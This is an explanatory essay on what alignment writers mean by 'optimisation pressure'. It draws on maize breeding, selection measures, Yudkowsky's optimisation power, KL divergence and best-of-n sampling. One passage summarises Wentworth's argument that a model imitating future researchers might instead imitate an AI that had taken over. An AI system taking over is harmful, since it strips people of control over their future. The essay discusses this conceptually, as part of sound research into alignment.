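# What "optimisation pressure" means

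## What is optimisation pressure, and why is its meaning in question?

Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, speak of "optimisation pressure" when some process pushes a system towards scoring well by some standard. The process may be natural selection, the training of a neural network or a person choosing among designs. The term is also common in agent foundations, a more mathematical field concerned with what an agent is and how agents come about. Writers in both fields argue that a system that has undergone a lot of optimisation pressure will have certain properties or fail in certain ways, but they seldom state what the pressure consists of or how to measure it.

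The LessWrong Wiki entry *Optimization daemons* is typical. It defines an optimisation daemon as an optimiser that results from "heavy optimization pressure on a different system". Its example is human beings, because natural selection favoured reproduction and produced creatures whose goals no longer reliably match it. The definition depends on the word "heavy" but gives no scale for it.

### The phrase on Arbital and a reader's comment

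The same difficulty is plainer on Arbital, a website that hosted many of the alignment writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (last updated in December 2015), Yudkowsky and alexei claim that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been subject to "strong, general optimization pressures". They use the phrase, with small variations, three times in their first two sentences. Later they refer to "large amounts of cognitive optimization" and to agents that optimise themselves "heavily and generally". They don't define any of these expressions or give a unit for them. Yudkowsky and Bagiński tidied the wording in a November 2025 revision but kept the phrase.

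The page's one hint is a case in which the thesis would fail. Yudkowsky and alexei describe people creating a powerful intelligence by running known algorithms with a great deal of computing power, then somehow preventing it from modifying itself or creating other agents. So computing power alone cannot be what they mean by strong and general pressure.

In a tentative comment on Arbital's page, a reader tried to work out the meaning word by word. The reader took "pressure" to be "something like a selective filter", a process that keeps some candidates and discards others according to a trait, and "strong" to mean that the filter selected strongly for that trait. The reader could only guess that a table in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on advanced AI, contained examples.

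The reader supposes that "optimization" adds the idea of persistence to "selection", meaning that the filter favoured one trait, in the same direction, for many "generations". The reader also wonders whether "the same narrow target" would be more accurate than "the same direction". A different suggestion is that the word describes the make-up of the finished agent, in which all of the many elements serve a single trait and no other trait was a strong competitor.

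The reader finds "general" just as hard to interpret. It might mean "not narrow", as in "general intelligence". It might describe the result of the pressure, so that the agent has come under strong pressure towards being a general optimiser, a system able to pursue many kinds of ends in many kinds of situation. The reader thinks this fits the grammar less well, and sees no obvious difference in substance from the first meaning. Or it might mean "along many/all axes", where an axis is one trait or ability on which candidates differ. This leaves open which axes count, but the reader does not find the gap very troubling.

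Both of those last judgements seem too quick. Selection along many axes is a property of the filter, and we need evidence to tell whether such a filter produces agents that are general optimisers. A definition that equates this kind of selection with producing general optimisers would settle that question without evidence.

### The basic concepts, in a field of maize

A selective filter is easiest to see at work in breeding. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* cites the differences in body weight and behaviour among dog breeds as a familiar result. There are better numbers for maize, from an experiment that C. G. Hopkins began at the University of Illinois in 1896 and that ran for more than a century. According to *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds*, the experiment started with a variety called Burr's White, breeding one strain from the ears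 with the most protein and another from the ears with the least. The experimenters then repeated the choice within each strain, generation after generation.

The starting population had 8–12% protein. After 100 generations, the high-protein strain had 32% and the low-protein strain had 4%, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. In parallel strains that the experimenters selected for oil, oil content went from 4–6% to 20% in the high-oil strain and 1% in the low-oil strain.

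The ears are the candidates, and protein content is the trait. The filter is the rule "keep the highest-scoring ears". A generation, or round, is one cycle of growing the plants, measuring them and planting the survivors' seed. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* notes that a generation took a year in this experiment.

Selection can move the average only if two further conditions hold. The candidates must vary, since a breeder whose ears all held exactly 10% protein would have nothing to choose between. The offspring must also inherit some of the difference. If the best ears owed their protein only to a patch of richer soil, their seed would grow into ordinary plants the next year, and the breeder could select for decades without changing the average. *Why we don’t want another “Synthesis”* credits the first genetics textbook, which Punnett published in 1905, with the distinction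 between mutations, which offspring inherit, and fluctuations, which they do not.

Comparing filters also requires a measure of how much candidates differ. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly a candidate's typical distance from the average. Suppose, for illustration, that the ears in a field average 10% protein with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that their scores follow a bell curve. About two thirds of the ears then have between 9% and 11% protein, and only about one in 44 has more than 12%, which is two standard deviations above the average. Counting in standard deviations lets us compare a gain in protein with a gain in a dog's weight, even though the two are measured in different units.

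The severity of the filter also has a unit, the bit. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates. A breeder who starts with 1,024 ears applies one bit by keeping the best 512, two bits by keeping the best 256, and ten bits by keeping only the best ear. In general, keeping one candidate in 2<sup>k</sup> takes k bits, so keeping the one ear in 44 that is above 12% takes about five and a half bits.

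A count of bits leaves out a lot, including which trait was selected. Someone who chose ears by colour could apply ten bits of selection, as the protein breeder did, but the protein content would stay about the same unless colour and protein were correlated.

In the field example, "optimization" could mean selection in a steady direction, which always keeps the highest-scoring ears, or selection towards a narrow target, which keeps the ears nearest to 15%. The two rules pick much the same ears while the whole field is well below 15%, but they diverge once the field reaches it.

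Even after a century of consistent selection, the maize poorly fits the idea that every element of the thing being selected serves one trait. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that protein stopped falling in the low-protein strain, presumably because it had reached the minimum a seed needs to live. Survival competed strongly with low protein throughout, though no breeder had selected for it. If optimisation pressure requires that nothing compete with the chosen trait, the Illinois experiment applied none.

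It is also unclear how many generations count as "many". *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels* summarises work by Scott and colleagues, who selected maize for methionine, one of the building blocks of protein. After four generations, their high and low lines differed by 17.6%.

### The older term: selection pressure

Biologists used the term "selection pressure" long before anyone wrote about AI alignment. Sewall Wright, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of evolution, used it in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution* (1942) without presenting it as new. He wanted a common measure for influences as different as mutation, immigration and selection, so he measured each by its effect on gene frequency, the share of a population's copies of a gene that are of one particular version. In this usage, a pressure is anything that tends to shift that share systematically.

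Wright states that there can be no selection pressure without at least two alternatives, which is the requirement of variation again. He also separates the pressure from its accumulated result, writing that "the slightest continuing unbalanced pressure on gene frequency tends to cause cumulative change". A weak pressure can therefore produce a large change if it continues, so the size of a change is a poor guide to the strength of the pressure behind it. Wright also allows that selection may vary in intensity and direction from place to place and time to time, and that opposing selection pressures may keep a population from changing. A selection pressure therefore need not persist in one direction. If "optimisation pressure" includes persistence by definition, as the reader of the Arbital page supposed, it is a narrower notion than selection pressure.

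Biologists have also argued over whether selection is a force. Hugo de Vries, an early geneticist, wrote in 1905 that natural selection "is only a sieve, and not a force of nature" (quoted in *Why we don’t want another “Synthesis”*). The biologist Jerry Coyne made much the same point in *“Selection pressures” are metaphors* (2013), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, using the example of brown bears in a white landscape. Bears with genes for a lighter coat get closer to seals before the seals notice them, eat better and leave more offspring, so the next generation is slightly lighter on average. Nothing pushes the bears towards white, and "selective pressure to become light-colored" is shorthand for this sorting of genes. Coyne considers the shorthand harmless because anyone can understand what it stands for after a minute's explanation.

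The biologist David Haig defended the shorthand on other grounds in a 2014 paper, excerpted in Science-Education-Research's *selection pressure summarises many reproductive outcomes*. He argues that a selection pressure sums up many births and deaths, just as the pressure of a gas sums up the motions of a vast number of molecules. Nobody would understand the gas better by tracking each collision. The comparison is good. Gas pressure is a legitimate quantity because physicists can state exactly what it summarises and how to compute it. Wright could do the same for selection pressure, at least under the simplifying assumptions of his model. Writers who apply the word to AI should likewise explain what it summarises and how to compute it.

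### Optimisation without an agreed definition

That account is hard to give because the meaning of "optimisation" is unsettled too. In *Defining optimization*, the agent-foundations group Dovetail states that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Dovetail treats the search for a definition as a core research problem, and hopes that a good one would lead to practical methods for working out the strength, robustness and target of an optimisation process.

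Dovetail lists difficult cases that show why intuition is not enough to identify an optimiser. Screwing a cap on a bottle of water sharply reduces the number of places where the water can end up, much as an optimiser narrows the range of outcomes, but hardly anyone would call the cap an optimiser. Some simple physical systems settle into the same state from many starting points, as a marble does in a bowl. Most proposed definitions count these systems as optimising, and Dovetail is inclined to accept this and call them uninteresting optimisers. One can also claim that any system was optimising for the exact outcome it reached.

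The selective-filter reading excludes the cap and the marble, because neither case involves a set of candidates, a comparison between them or a next generation. It has more trouble with the claim about outcomes, because an observer can look back at the survivors of any filter and describe them as selected for whatever they happen to share. The definition therefore has to identify the selected trait from how the filter works. The reading is also limited to processes that have candidates to filter, which may exclude neural network training.

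That last worry has led some people to distrust the term altogether. Turner, in *Dreams of AI alignment*, lists "Optimization pressure" among names that build in conclusions nobody has argued for. A commenter called mesaoptimizer agreed, calling it a "pre-theoretic concept" that people wrongly equate with gradient updates, the small numerical adjustments by which training alters a network. Another commenter under Turner's post wished that people would give up the word "optimize" and instead describe the feedback loop's steps, where it operates, whether it has the same effect each time round, and its side effects.

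Others in the discussion objected that imprecise wording does not prove that the thinking behind it is imprecise. One proposed criticising arguments instead of vocabulary, and restating an argument in plainer terms to show the mistake. This seems the fairer test. Applying it to the Arbital phrase would mean replacing "strong, general optimization pressures" with a description of the process and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

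Doing so means splitting the reader's comment into separate questions. What makes one filter stronger than another, and is the number of bits the right measure? What can many generations of selection achieve that a single severe filter cannot? Does the pressure have to keep the same direction or have a narrow target, or can it shift? Does "general" mean selection along many axes, and if so, which? Does that kind of selection tend to produce a general optimiser, or only a system that is good at what the filter happened to test? The reader also doubted that filtering for powerful agents would leave mainly those that had come under strong, general pressure, and that doubt is hard to assess until "optimisation pressure" is defined.

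## What makes a selective pressure strong?

Breeders and evolutionary biologists measure the strength of one round of selection in several ways. These measures apply at different stages, from sorting the candidates to the traits of the next generation. A definition of optimisation pressure therefore has to specify which stage "pressure" refers to.

### Measures for a single round

The selection coefficient, written s, suits candidates that come in distinct types. It is the fraction by which one type's reproductive success falls short of the best type's. If Coyne's bears with the dark version of a coat gene leave 80 surviving cubs for every 100 left by those with the light version, the selection coefficient against the dark version is 0.2.

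The same selection coefficient can change a population quickly or slowly, depending on how common the gene already is. Suppose each bear carries a single copy of the gene. If half the bears start out light, one generation raises their share to 55.6%. If only 1% start out light, their share rises to about 1.25%. By Wright's measure, the change in gene frequency, the first population is under more than twenty times as much pressure as the second, even though light bears have the same advantage over dark bears in both.

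Protein content varies continuously. Breeders measure selection on such a trait by the selection differential, S, which is the mean of the selected candidates minus the mean of all candidates. Suppose the breeder in the illustrative maize field (mean 10%, standard deviation one percentage point) keeps the top tenth of the ears. If protein content follows a bell curve, those ears all have more than 11.28% protein and average 11.76%, so S is 1.76 percentage points.

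Dividing S by the trait's standard deviation, σ, gives the selection intensity, i = S/σ. In the maize field, i is also 1.76, but it has no unit. A dog breeder who mates only the heaviest tenth of the dogs also applies an intensity of 1.76 if the weights follow a bell curve.

Both numbers describe the parents. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts how the offspring will differ from the previous generation. R is the response to selection, the change in the trait's mean from one generation to the next. h² is the heritability, the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up, since parents pass these on predictably. If h² is 0.5, the offspring keep half of their parents' advantage and average 10.88% protein, a gain of 0.88 standard deviations. S is an average over both parents, so if the breeder chose only the mothers and the pollen came from the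 whole field, S and R would both halve.

Keeping the top tenth takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of selection. The table gives the same quantities for other filters on a trait with a bell-shaped distribution.

| Share of candidates kept | Bits of selection | Selection intensity (i) | Response when h² = 0.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
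| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.37 | 1.68 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.95 | 2.47 |

Bits and intensity rank these filters in the same order, but they differ in how much stronger they make one filter than another. Tightening a filter from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 doubles the bits and multiplies the number of candidates the breeder must examine by a thousand, but it raises the intensity by less than half. This is because extreme candidates are so rare on a bell curve that each further bit produces a smaller gain.

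### How strong is selection in nature?

In the wild, no breeder sets a cutoff, so biologists estimate how steeply fitness rises with a trait. They record each organism's survival, mating success or number of offspring, divide it by the population average, and fit a line to the results plotted against the trait. The slope of this line is the selection gradient. Multiplying it by the trait's standard deviation gives the change in relative fitness per standard deviation of the trait. When the study covers only one trait, this equals the selection intensity.

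Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001), in *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, collected more than 2,500 such estimates from 63 studies of 62 species, published from 1984 to 1997. Over 80% of the estimates concerned the organism's size or shape. The median gradient, ignoring signs, was 0.16. A maize breeder could produce an intensity of 0.16 by discarding the worst 8% of the ears, which is about an eighth of a bit of selection.

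Kingsolver and colleagues concluded that directional selection on most traits is weak, as did Hoekstra and colleagues (2001) in a companion review, *Strength and tempo of directional selection in the wild*. Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection*, thought this conclusion depended on the unit of measurement. They objected that the earlier reviews had no criterion for calling selection strong, and that the standard deviation is a poor unit because it depends on the population as well as on the selection.

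They illustrated the second point with two imaginary populations. In both, relative fitness rises by 0.1 for each unit of the trait, so selection is the same. Both have a non-heritable variance of 10, but the heritable variance is 10 in the first population and 5 in the second. One standard deviation therefore spans more units of the trait in the first population, so selection measured in standard deviations is 0.45 there and 0.39 in the second.

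Hereford and colleagues preferred to multiply the gradient by the trait's mean, which gives the proportional change in fitness for a proportional change in the trait. A value of 0.5 means that a 10% increase in the trait goes with a 5% increase in fitness. Fitness itself always has a value of exactly 1, which is a natural benchmark because few people would deny that selection on fitness is strong. The scale only works for traits with a true zero, such as size or number of flowers, and not for flowering date.

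A search of the literature from 1984 to 2003 for field studies of natural populations found only 38 that reported the means and standard deviations needed for the calculation. These studies yielded 340 estimates from analyses that held at least one other trait constant. The median estimate was 0.54, which means that selection on the typical trait was about half as strong as selection on fitness itself. A quarter of the estimates exceeded 1.34.

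Part of this is a statistical artefact. A trait under no selection will still produce small positive and negative estimates by chance, and dropping the signs makes them all positive. Hereford and colleagues corrected for this where the studies gave standard errors, and the median fell from 0.50 to 0.31, which is still strong by their benchmark. In standard deviations, however, the median for their own collection was 0.09, or 0.06 after correction, which is lower than the figure Kingsolver and colleagues had described as weak.

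They also argued that even small gradients, when measured in standard deviations, mean stronger selection than they seem to. Most populations of modest size span at least four standard deviations. With a gradient of 0.16, individuals at the two ends differ by 0.64 in relative fitness, so the least fit are only about half as fit as the fittest.

Hereford and colleagues did not think their estimates were typical of all traits. The average study measured 3.5 traits, and they found it hard to see how a population could withstand selection this strong on even 50. Researchers may have picked traits they expected to matter. Good territory can also make an animal both large and fertile, so size appears to cause fertility. Most studies also measured only part of fitness. For traits that affect the number of offspring, the corrected median was 0.23, but fertility is only one influence on a population's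 growth. Adjusting for this with figures from bird studies lowered the estimate to 0.06.

A later review co-written by Arlinghaus and Dieckmann also found the standard deviation less suitable than the mean for comparing selection in wild populations. The standard deviation is still the right unit for predicting how far a trait will shift relative to the spread of the population, as breeders do. The word "strong" in Arbital's "strong, general optimization pressures" has no definite meaning until the writer gives a unit and a benchmark. Biologists have much better data than AI researchers, and they have still reached opposite conclusions by choosing different units and benchmarks.

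Strong selection in one season may not produce lasting change, either. Selection may later change direction, as Wright allowed. *What Limits Directional Selection?*, which combined the 2001 data with a much larger set of later estimates, notes that selection on a correlated trait may also oppose it.

### Effort and result

Yudkowsky proposed a measure that applies to any process with a preferred outcome, whether or not it involves reproduction. He sketched it in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it later that year in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The calculation has four steps.

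1. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best by the standard that the process is pursuing.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred.
3. Divide by the total number of possible outcomes. This gives the chance of doing as well by picking an outcome at random.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of one over that chance. The result is the optimisation power in bits.

A process that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes scores two bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. One that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. For an infinite space of outcomes, the count is replaced by a measure, which assigns a size to each region of the space. Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if there were no optimisation.

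The score from the four steps doesn't depend on how the process reached the outcome. Imagine two people who open a lock with 1,024 possible combinations. One tries combinations until the lock opens, and the other reads the right one from a note. Both score ten bits, because each hit one outcome in 1,024.

A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts evaluations, time or resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials and how many of them must happen one after another. The score seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem, so the commenter asked why it should be called "power".

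Yudkowsky deliberately left effort out of his measure. Another reader had felt that finding the highest peak in a landscape with many hills should count for more than climbing the only hill in another, even if the two peaks are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that this would measure effort, which depends on who is searching. He gave the example of a program that plays provably correct checkers. If a task stops requiring optimisation power once someone has a mechanical method for it, then playing checkers perfectly now requires none, which he evidently considered absurd. To measure intelligence rather than optimisation power, *Optimization* suggests dividing that power by the resources used. This is why Yudkowsky considers evolution stupid by human standards, despite what it has produced.

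A commenter who reread *Measuring Optimization Power* realised that they had been confusing power with effort for years. They described power as the effect an observer sees in the world, regardless of how the search worked. They said that effort, "which we sometimes call pressure, as in “applying optimization pressure”", depends heavily on the searcher, and compared it to the number of training epochs (passes through the training data) multiplied by the resources each one uses.

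Effort is a poor measure of pressure, although it matches how people talk. Someone can apply pressure before knowing whether it will have any effect, and can apply a lot of pressure to something that does not move. Four maize fields, each with 1,000 ears, illustrate the problem with measuring effort. In every field a breeder measures the protein in all the ears and plants seed from 100 of them, so the labour is the same.

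- In the first field, the breeder keeps the best 100 ears, and heritability is 0.5. The next crop improves by 0.88 standard deviations.
- In the second, the breeder does the same, but heritability is only 0.1. The crop improves by 0.18 standard deviations.
- In the third, all the plants are genetically identical, and the ears differ only because the soil does. Heritability is zero, and so is the improvement.
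- In the fourth, heritability is 0.5, but the breeder loses the labels after measuring and plants 100 ears at random. The crop does not improve.

The crops in the last two fields fail to improve for different reasons. In the field of identical plants, the breeder chose parents with far more protein than average, so the selection differential is 1.76 standard deviations, as in the first two fields. In the field where the labels went missing, the breeder did all the work of selecting, but the parents had only about average protein, so the differential is about zero.

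In the breeder's equation, S is the selection, R is the result, and the heritability h² converts S into R. Labour does not appear. Of the three quantities, S best fits what biologists mean by a selection pressure and what the Arbital reader meant by a filter that selects strongly for a trait. On this reading, the strength of an optimisation pressure is how far the candidates a filter selects exceed, on average, the pool it selects from. Compute and trials are used to apply the pressure, and optimisation power measures its result. A writer who infers a large result from a strong pressure therefore needs to show that something converts one into the other, as heritability does in breeding.

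### Distance from a default

Another difficulty with optimisation power is that the score depends on which outcomes are ranked. In the first maize field, a typical plant of the new crop has 10.88% protein. About 19% of plants in an unselected field would have at least that much, so the typical plant scores 2.4 bits. But if the outcome is the average of a crop of 1,000 plants, the score is more than 500 bits, because an unselected crop would almost never average 10.88% by chance. Even without selection the score is not zero. The median plant in an unselected field scores one bit, because half of the plants have at least as much protein.

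*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces Yudkowsky's count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if someone takes a standard action. The optimisation power of an outcome is the negative base-2 logarithm of the default probability of getting an outcome at least as good. If an action's results are uncertain, its optimisation power is the average over its possible results.

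The post also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three prizes are equally likely, and somebody wins the second-best. Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.58 bits whether the prizes are £100, £99 and £1 or £100, £2 and £1, although the second prize is nearly as good as the best in the first case and nearly as bad as the worst in the second. A utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, would capture this difference. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, just as temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a sound measure should give the same answer whichever scale the user picks.

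One measure tried in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* counts each utility upwards from the worst outcome. The score then no longer depends on the scale, but it does depend on how bad the worst outcome is. Adding a zero-probability catastrophe to the list of outcomes could therefore change the score of an ordinary result.

Another attempt to measure optimisation in bits starts from work by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who showed how to turn a utility function into a probability distribution. Maximising expected utility is then the same task as minimising cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe what happens in a code designed for that distribution. But the post's calculation shows that each extra bit of optimisation is just one extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits without changing any choice.

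One commenter thought the missing utilities mattered little. On this view, optimisation means only that a system moves up an ordering, and numerical utilities are needed only when an agent has to choose between gambles. If that is right, Yudkowsky's measure is adequate for a filter, which only has to rank its candidates. Another commenter thought the default was almost the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and working out exactly how likely the taco was in each place is most of the task of working out how hard it was to get.

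Machine-learning researchers have a standard way to measure distance from a default, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL divergence. For a default distribution p and a new distribution q, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. For each outcome, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is the factor by which the new process has made that outcome more or less likely. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this factor over the outcomes that the new process produces. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. Papers on machine learning generally use natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

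For a clean cut-off, the KL divergence equals the bits of selection. When a breeder keeps the top tenth of a large field, every surviving kind of ear becomes ten times as common, so the divergence between the selected ears and the field is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.3 bits. If h² is 0.5 and the crop keeps its spread, the divergence between the next crop and the old one is only 0.56 bits. A writer who uses the KL divergence therefore has to state whether it measures the selection or the result.

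Unlike optimisation power, the divergence can be calculated without ranking outcomes. This is convenient, but it means the divergence, like a count of bits, does not show whether the change was an improvement.

### The best of n samples

The simplest selective filter used on language models is best-of-n sampling. A developer draws n answers from a model, scores each with a reward function, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, so this is one round of selection among answers. Developers want to know how far the chosen answers stray from the model's normal output, because a model that strays little should keep most of its abilities. Many papers give the KL divergence between the two as log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats.

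The formula follows from the ranks of the answers. Each possible answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the model's answers that score lower. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n answers do, which happens with probability u<sup>n</sup>. The best answer's rank therefore has density n·u<sup>n−1</sup>, and since the density under the default is 1 everywhere, this is also the ratio q/p. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over the best-of-n answers is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

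For n = 10 this gives 1.40 nats, or 2.0 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for keeping the top tenth. Picking the best of ten random answers is a milder filter because about 35% of the time none of them falls in the model's top tenth. Similarly, the breeder who keeps the best of 1,024 ears applies ten bits of selection relative to the ears in the barn, but only about 8.6 bits relative to all the ears the variety might have grown.

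The derivation assumes that no two answers tie, which is true if scores vary continuously and no single answer has an appreciable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound for a model with a finite list of possible answers. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 earns the higher reward. Selection can at most make this model always output 1, a divergence of one bit, however large n becomes. But the formula gives two bits at n = 10 and grows without limit.

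Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is accurate when n² times δ is far below 1, which makes the same answer unlikely to appear twice among the n. Long answers from a language model often meet this condition, but answers to a multiple-choice question don't. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives corresponding bounds for other measures of distance. The KL divergence isn't symmetrical. In the opposite direction, from the default to the selected answers, its bound is n − 1 − log n, which at n = 1,000 is about 992 nats, compared with 5.9 in the usual direction.

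The binary model shows the same limit as the genetically identical maize, but at an earlier stage. A developer who draws 1,000 outputs instead of ten does a hundred times the work and gets almost no additional selection, because there was hardly any variation left to select from. Even with plenty of variation, the returns diminish. Beirami and colleagues showed that the best of n beats a single ordinary answer with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 91% for ten samples and 99.9% for a thousand. These results concern only the score that the filter uses. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* emphasises that the quality of that score determines whether the answers are any better by the standard the developer cares about.

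### Wentworth's "optimization pressure"

A dispute over the phrase "optimization pressure" itself also stems from a default. Wentworth used the phrase in a post about human mimicry, which means training a model to imitate alignment researchers and then asking it for work they have not yet done, such as a blog post from 2050. He imagined a future model estimating that humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI on its present course. Humanity would then need five bits of optimisation pressure to survive, or 20 if the chance were one in a million. Wentworth argued that mimicry could supply only a limited number of these bits. A model that predicts well and forecasts an AI takeover before 2050 would imitate the writings of the AI that took over.

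One reader wanted to distinguish how much optimisation people ask of the model from how improbable the world is that they ask it to describe. For example, a prompt can specify the weather on a long series of days. The exact sequence is extremely unlikely, but each day is ordinary, so the model needs hardly any optimisation to continue the text. Another reader suggested that they had both misunderstood Wentworth, and that he meant only how much the world has to change, measured in bits. Someone replied that this was wrong, or at least that Wentworth was inconsistent, because he had also written that the number of bits directly measures how far the model must generalise beyond its training data.

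The two interpretations use different defaults. The first uses the world's present course, and the bits measure how unlikely survival is on that course. The second uses the model's training text, and the bits measure how unusual the requested text would be. Wentworth treats the two as one quantity, but the weather example is a good reason to doubt this, since a request can be extremely improbable without requiring any unusual generalisation.

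Neither interpretation involves a filter, a set of candidates or a series of generations. Wentworth's five bits are a result that humanity needs, however it is achieved, so they are much closer to Yudkowsky's optimisation power than to a selection differential. The selective-filter reading therefore can't describe how everyone uses "optimisation pressure". At most it is a proposal for how to use the term when there is something to select from.

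## What do many rounds add to a single filter?

A breeder can apply ten bits of selection in one severe round or spread them over several milder ones. The reader of the Arbital page suspected that "optimization" implies a filter that favours the same trait for many generations. Abram Demski, an agent-foundations researcher, drew a similar contrast in *Selection vs Control* (2019), where he calls a filter the most basic example of selection but says its ability to optimise is limited because it has only one iteration. Natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats the filter.

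### Selection and control

Demski uses "selection" for any process that tries out candidates, evaluates each one and outputs one of them. Breeding and a computer search through possible designs both fit this description.

Demski contrasts selection with "control", and counts heat-seeking missiles, thermostats and plants as controllers. A heat-seeking missile flies only one path, using its sensors to correct its course on the way. Its target is small compared with all the places it could have hit, but those other flights never happen. To measure the missile's optimisation power, someone must first decide which other paths were possible and what an unguided flight would have looked like. Selection is much easier to measure, because the candidates exist and anyone can compare the winner with a random pick.

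Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program searches through many moves and evaluates each one, which is selection, but it can play only one and can't take it back, which is control. Even a search involves some control if each test takes a lot of time or computation, because the program must choose carefully what to test next.

Demski tried several ways of drawing a sharp line between selection and control and found exceptions to them. One was that in selection, earlier choices do not affect later options. But a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds has the same options every time, and Demski still considers this control because every pull wins or loses money. Another was that in selection, only the final result matters. But Demski regards evolution as obviously selection, even though every generation has to survive.

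Breeding over many years is also a mixed case. An ear that the Illinois breeders did not plant in 1896 was not available in 1897, and each year's choice of parents affected the variation available to later breeders. The missile is a different problem for the selective-filter reading because it hits a small target without filtering anything. On that reading, a controller applies no optimisation pressure, although selection among designs may have produced the controller.

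### Ten bits in one round or in several

Suppose two maize breeders each want to plant seed from 100 ears. Both start with the example field from earlier, which has a mean of 10% protein, a standard deviation of one percentage point and a heritability of 0.5. The first breeder measures 100,000 ears and keeps the best 100, or 1 in 1,000. The second measures 1,000 ears, keeps the best 100, and does the same with the next two crops. Three filters of 1 in 10 multiply to 1 in 1,000, so both breeders apply about ten bits of selection.

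By the breeder's equation, the first breeder's crop improves by 1.68 standard deviations, to 11.68% protein. The second breeder gains 0.88 standard deviations three times and ends at 12.63%, if every crop is as varied as the first. The second breeder also measures only 3,000 ears, but needs three years instead of one.

The first breeder does worse because ears far above the mean are rare. Tightening the filter from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 only raises the cutoff from 11.28% to 13.09% protein. The second breeder never has to find an ear that is rare in its own round, because the mean rises between rounds. By the third round the mean is about 11.76%, so the top tenth starts at 13.04%, a level that only about one ear in 840 reached in the original field.

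Dividing the ten bits among more rounds increases the gain further, as the table shows. The table assumes that heritability stays at 0.5, variation recovers after every round, and the breeder always keeps 100 ears.

| Rounds | Share kept in each round | Total shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Ears measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.68 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 32 | 2.25 | 6,400 |
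| 3 | 1 in 10 | 2.63 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 4 | 3.18 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 3.99 | 2,000 |

A breeder who wanted the three-round gain from a single round would have to keep only about one ear in five million.

What many rounds add depends on what happens between them. Suppose a breeder starts with 1,000 types of plant that can only make exact copies of themselves. The first round leaves the best 100 types, the second leaves the best ten of those, and the third leaves the best one. A single filter of 1 in 1,000 would have picked the same type. The extra rounds add nothing, except that measuring the survivors again might correct a mistake caused by a patch of rich soil.

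Sexual reproduction changes this by shuffling the survivors' genes into new combinations, so a crop can contain ears better than either parent. In the ten-round case, only about one plant in 30,000 in the original field would match a typical plant of the final crop, which gives that plant an optimisation power of about 15 bits. The breeder could achieve this with only ten bits of selection because shuffling kept producing better plants to select from.

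### Selecting the parts separately

Another way to get further than a single filter is to select the parts of a candidate separately. The blogger TsviBT worked out the mathematics in *The power of selection*. Suppose a candidate's score has a standard deviation of 1 and is the sum of k independent parts that vary equally. The variances of the parts add to 1, so each part has variance 1/k and standard deviation 1/√k.

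Suppose each candidate has k equal parts, and the best of n whole candidates scores E above the mean on average. The best of n versions of one part then scores an average of E/√k above that part's mean. Combining the best version of every part gives k times this, or √k × E, so selecting the parts separately multiplies the gain by √k.

TsviBT applies this to human chromosomes, of which a sperm or egg cell carries 23. If they all contributed equally to a trait, picking the best version of each chromosome would get √23 (about 4.8) times as far as picking the best whole cell. Real chromosomes differ in length by a factor of five, so the advantage is somewhat smaller.

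Selecting each part separately gives a larger gain because good and bad parts largely cancel out within a whole candidate. If a candidate has two equal halves, the best of 100 whole candidates is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Combining the best of 100 versions of each half gives about 3.5, close to the 3.9 expected from the best of 10,000 whole candidates. The two sets of halves can form 10,000 combinations, and the selector finds the best one with only 200 measurements.

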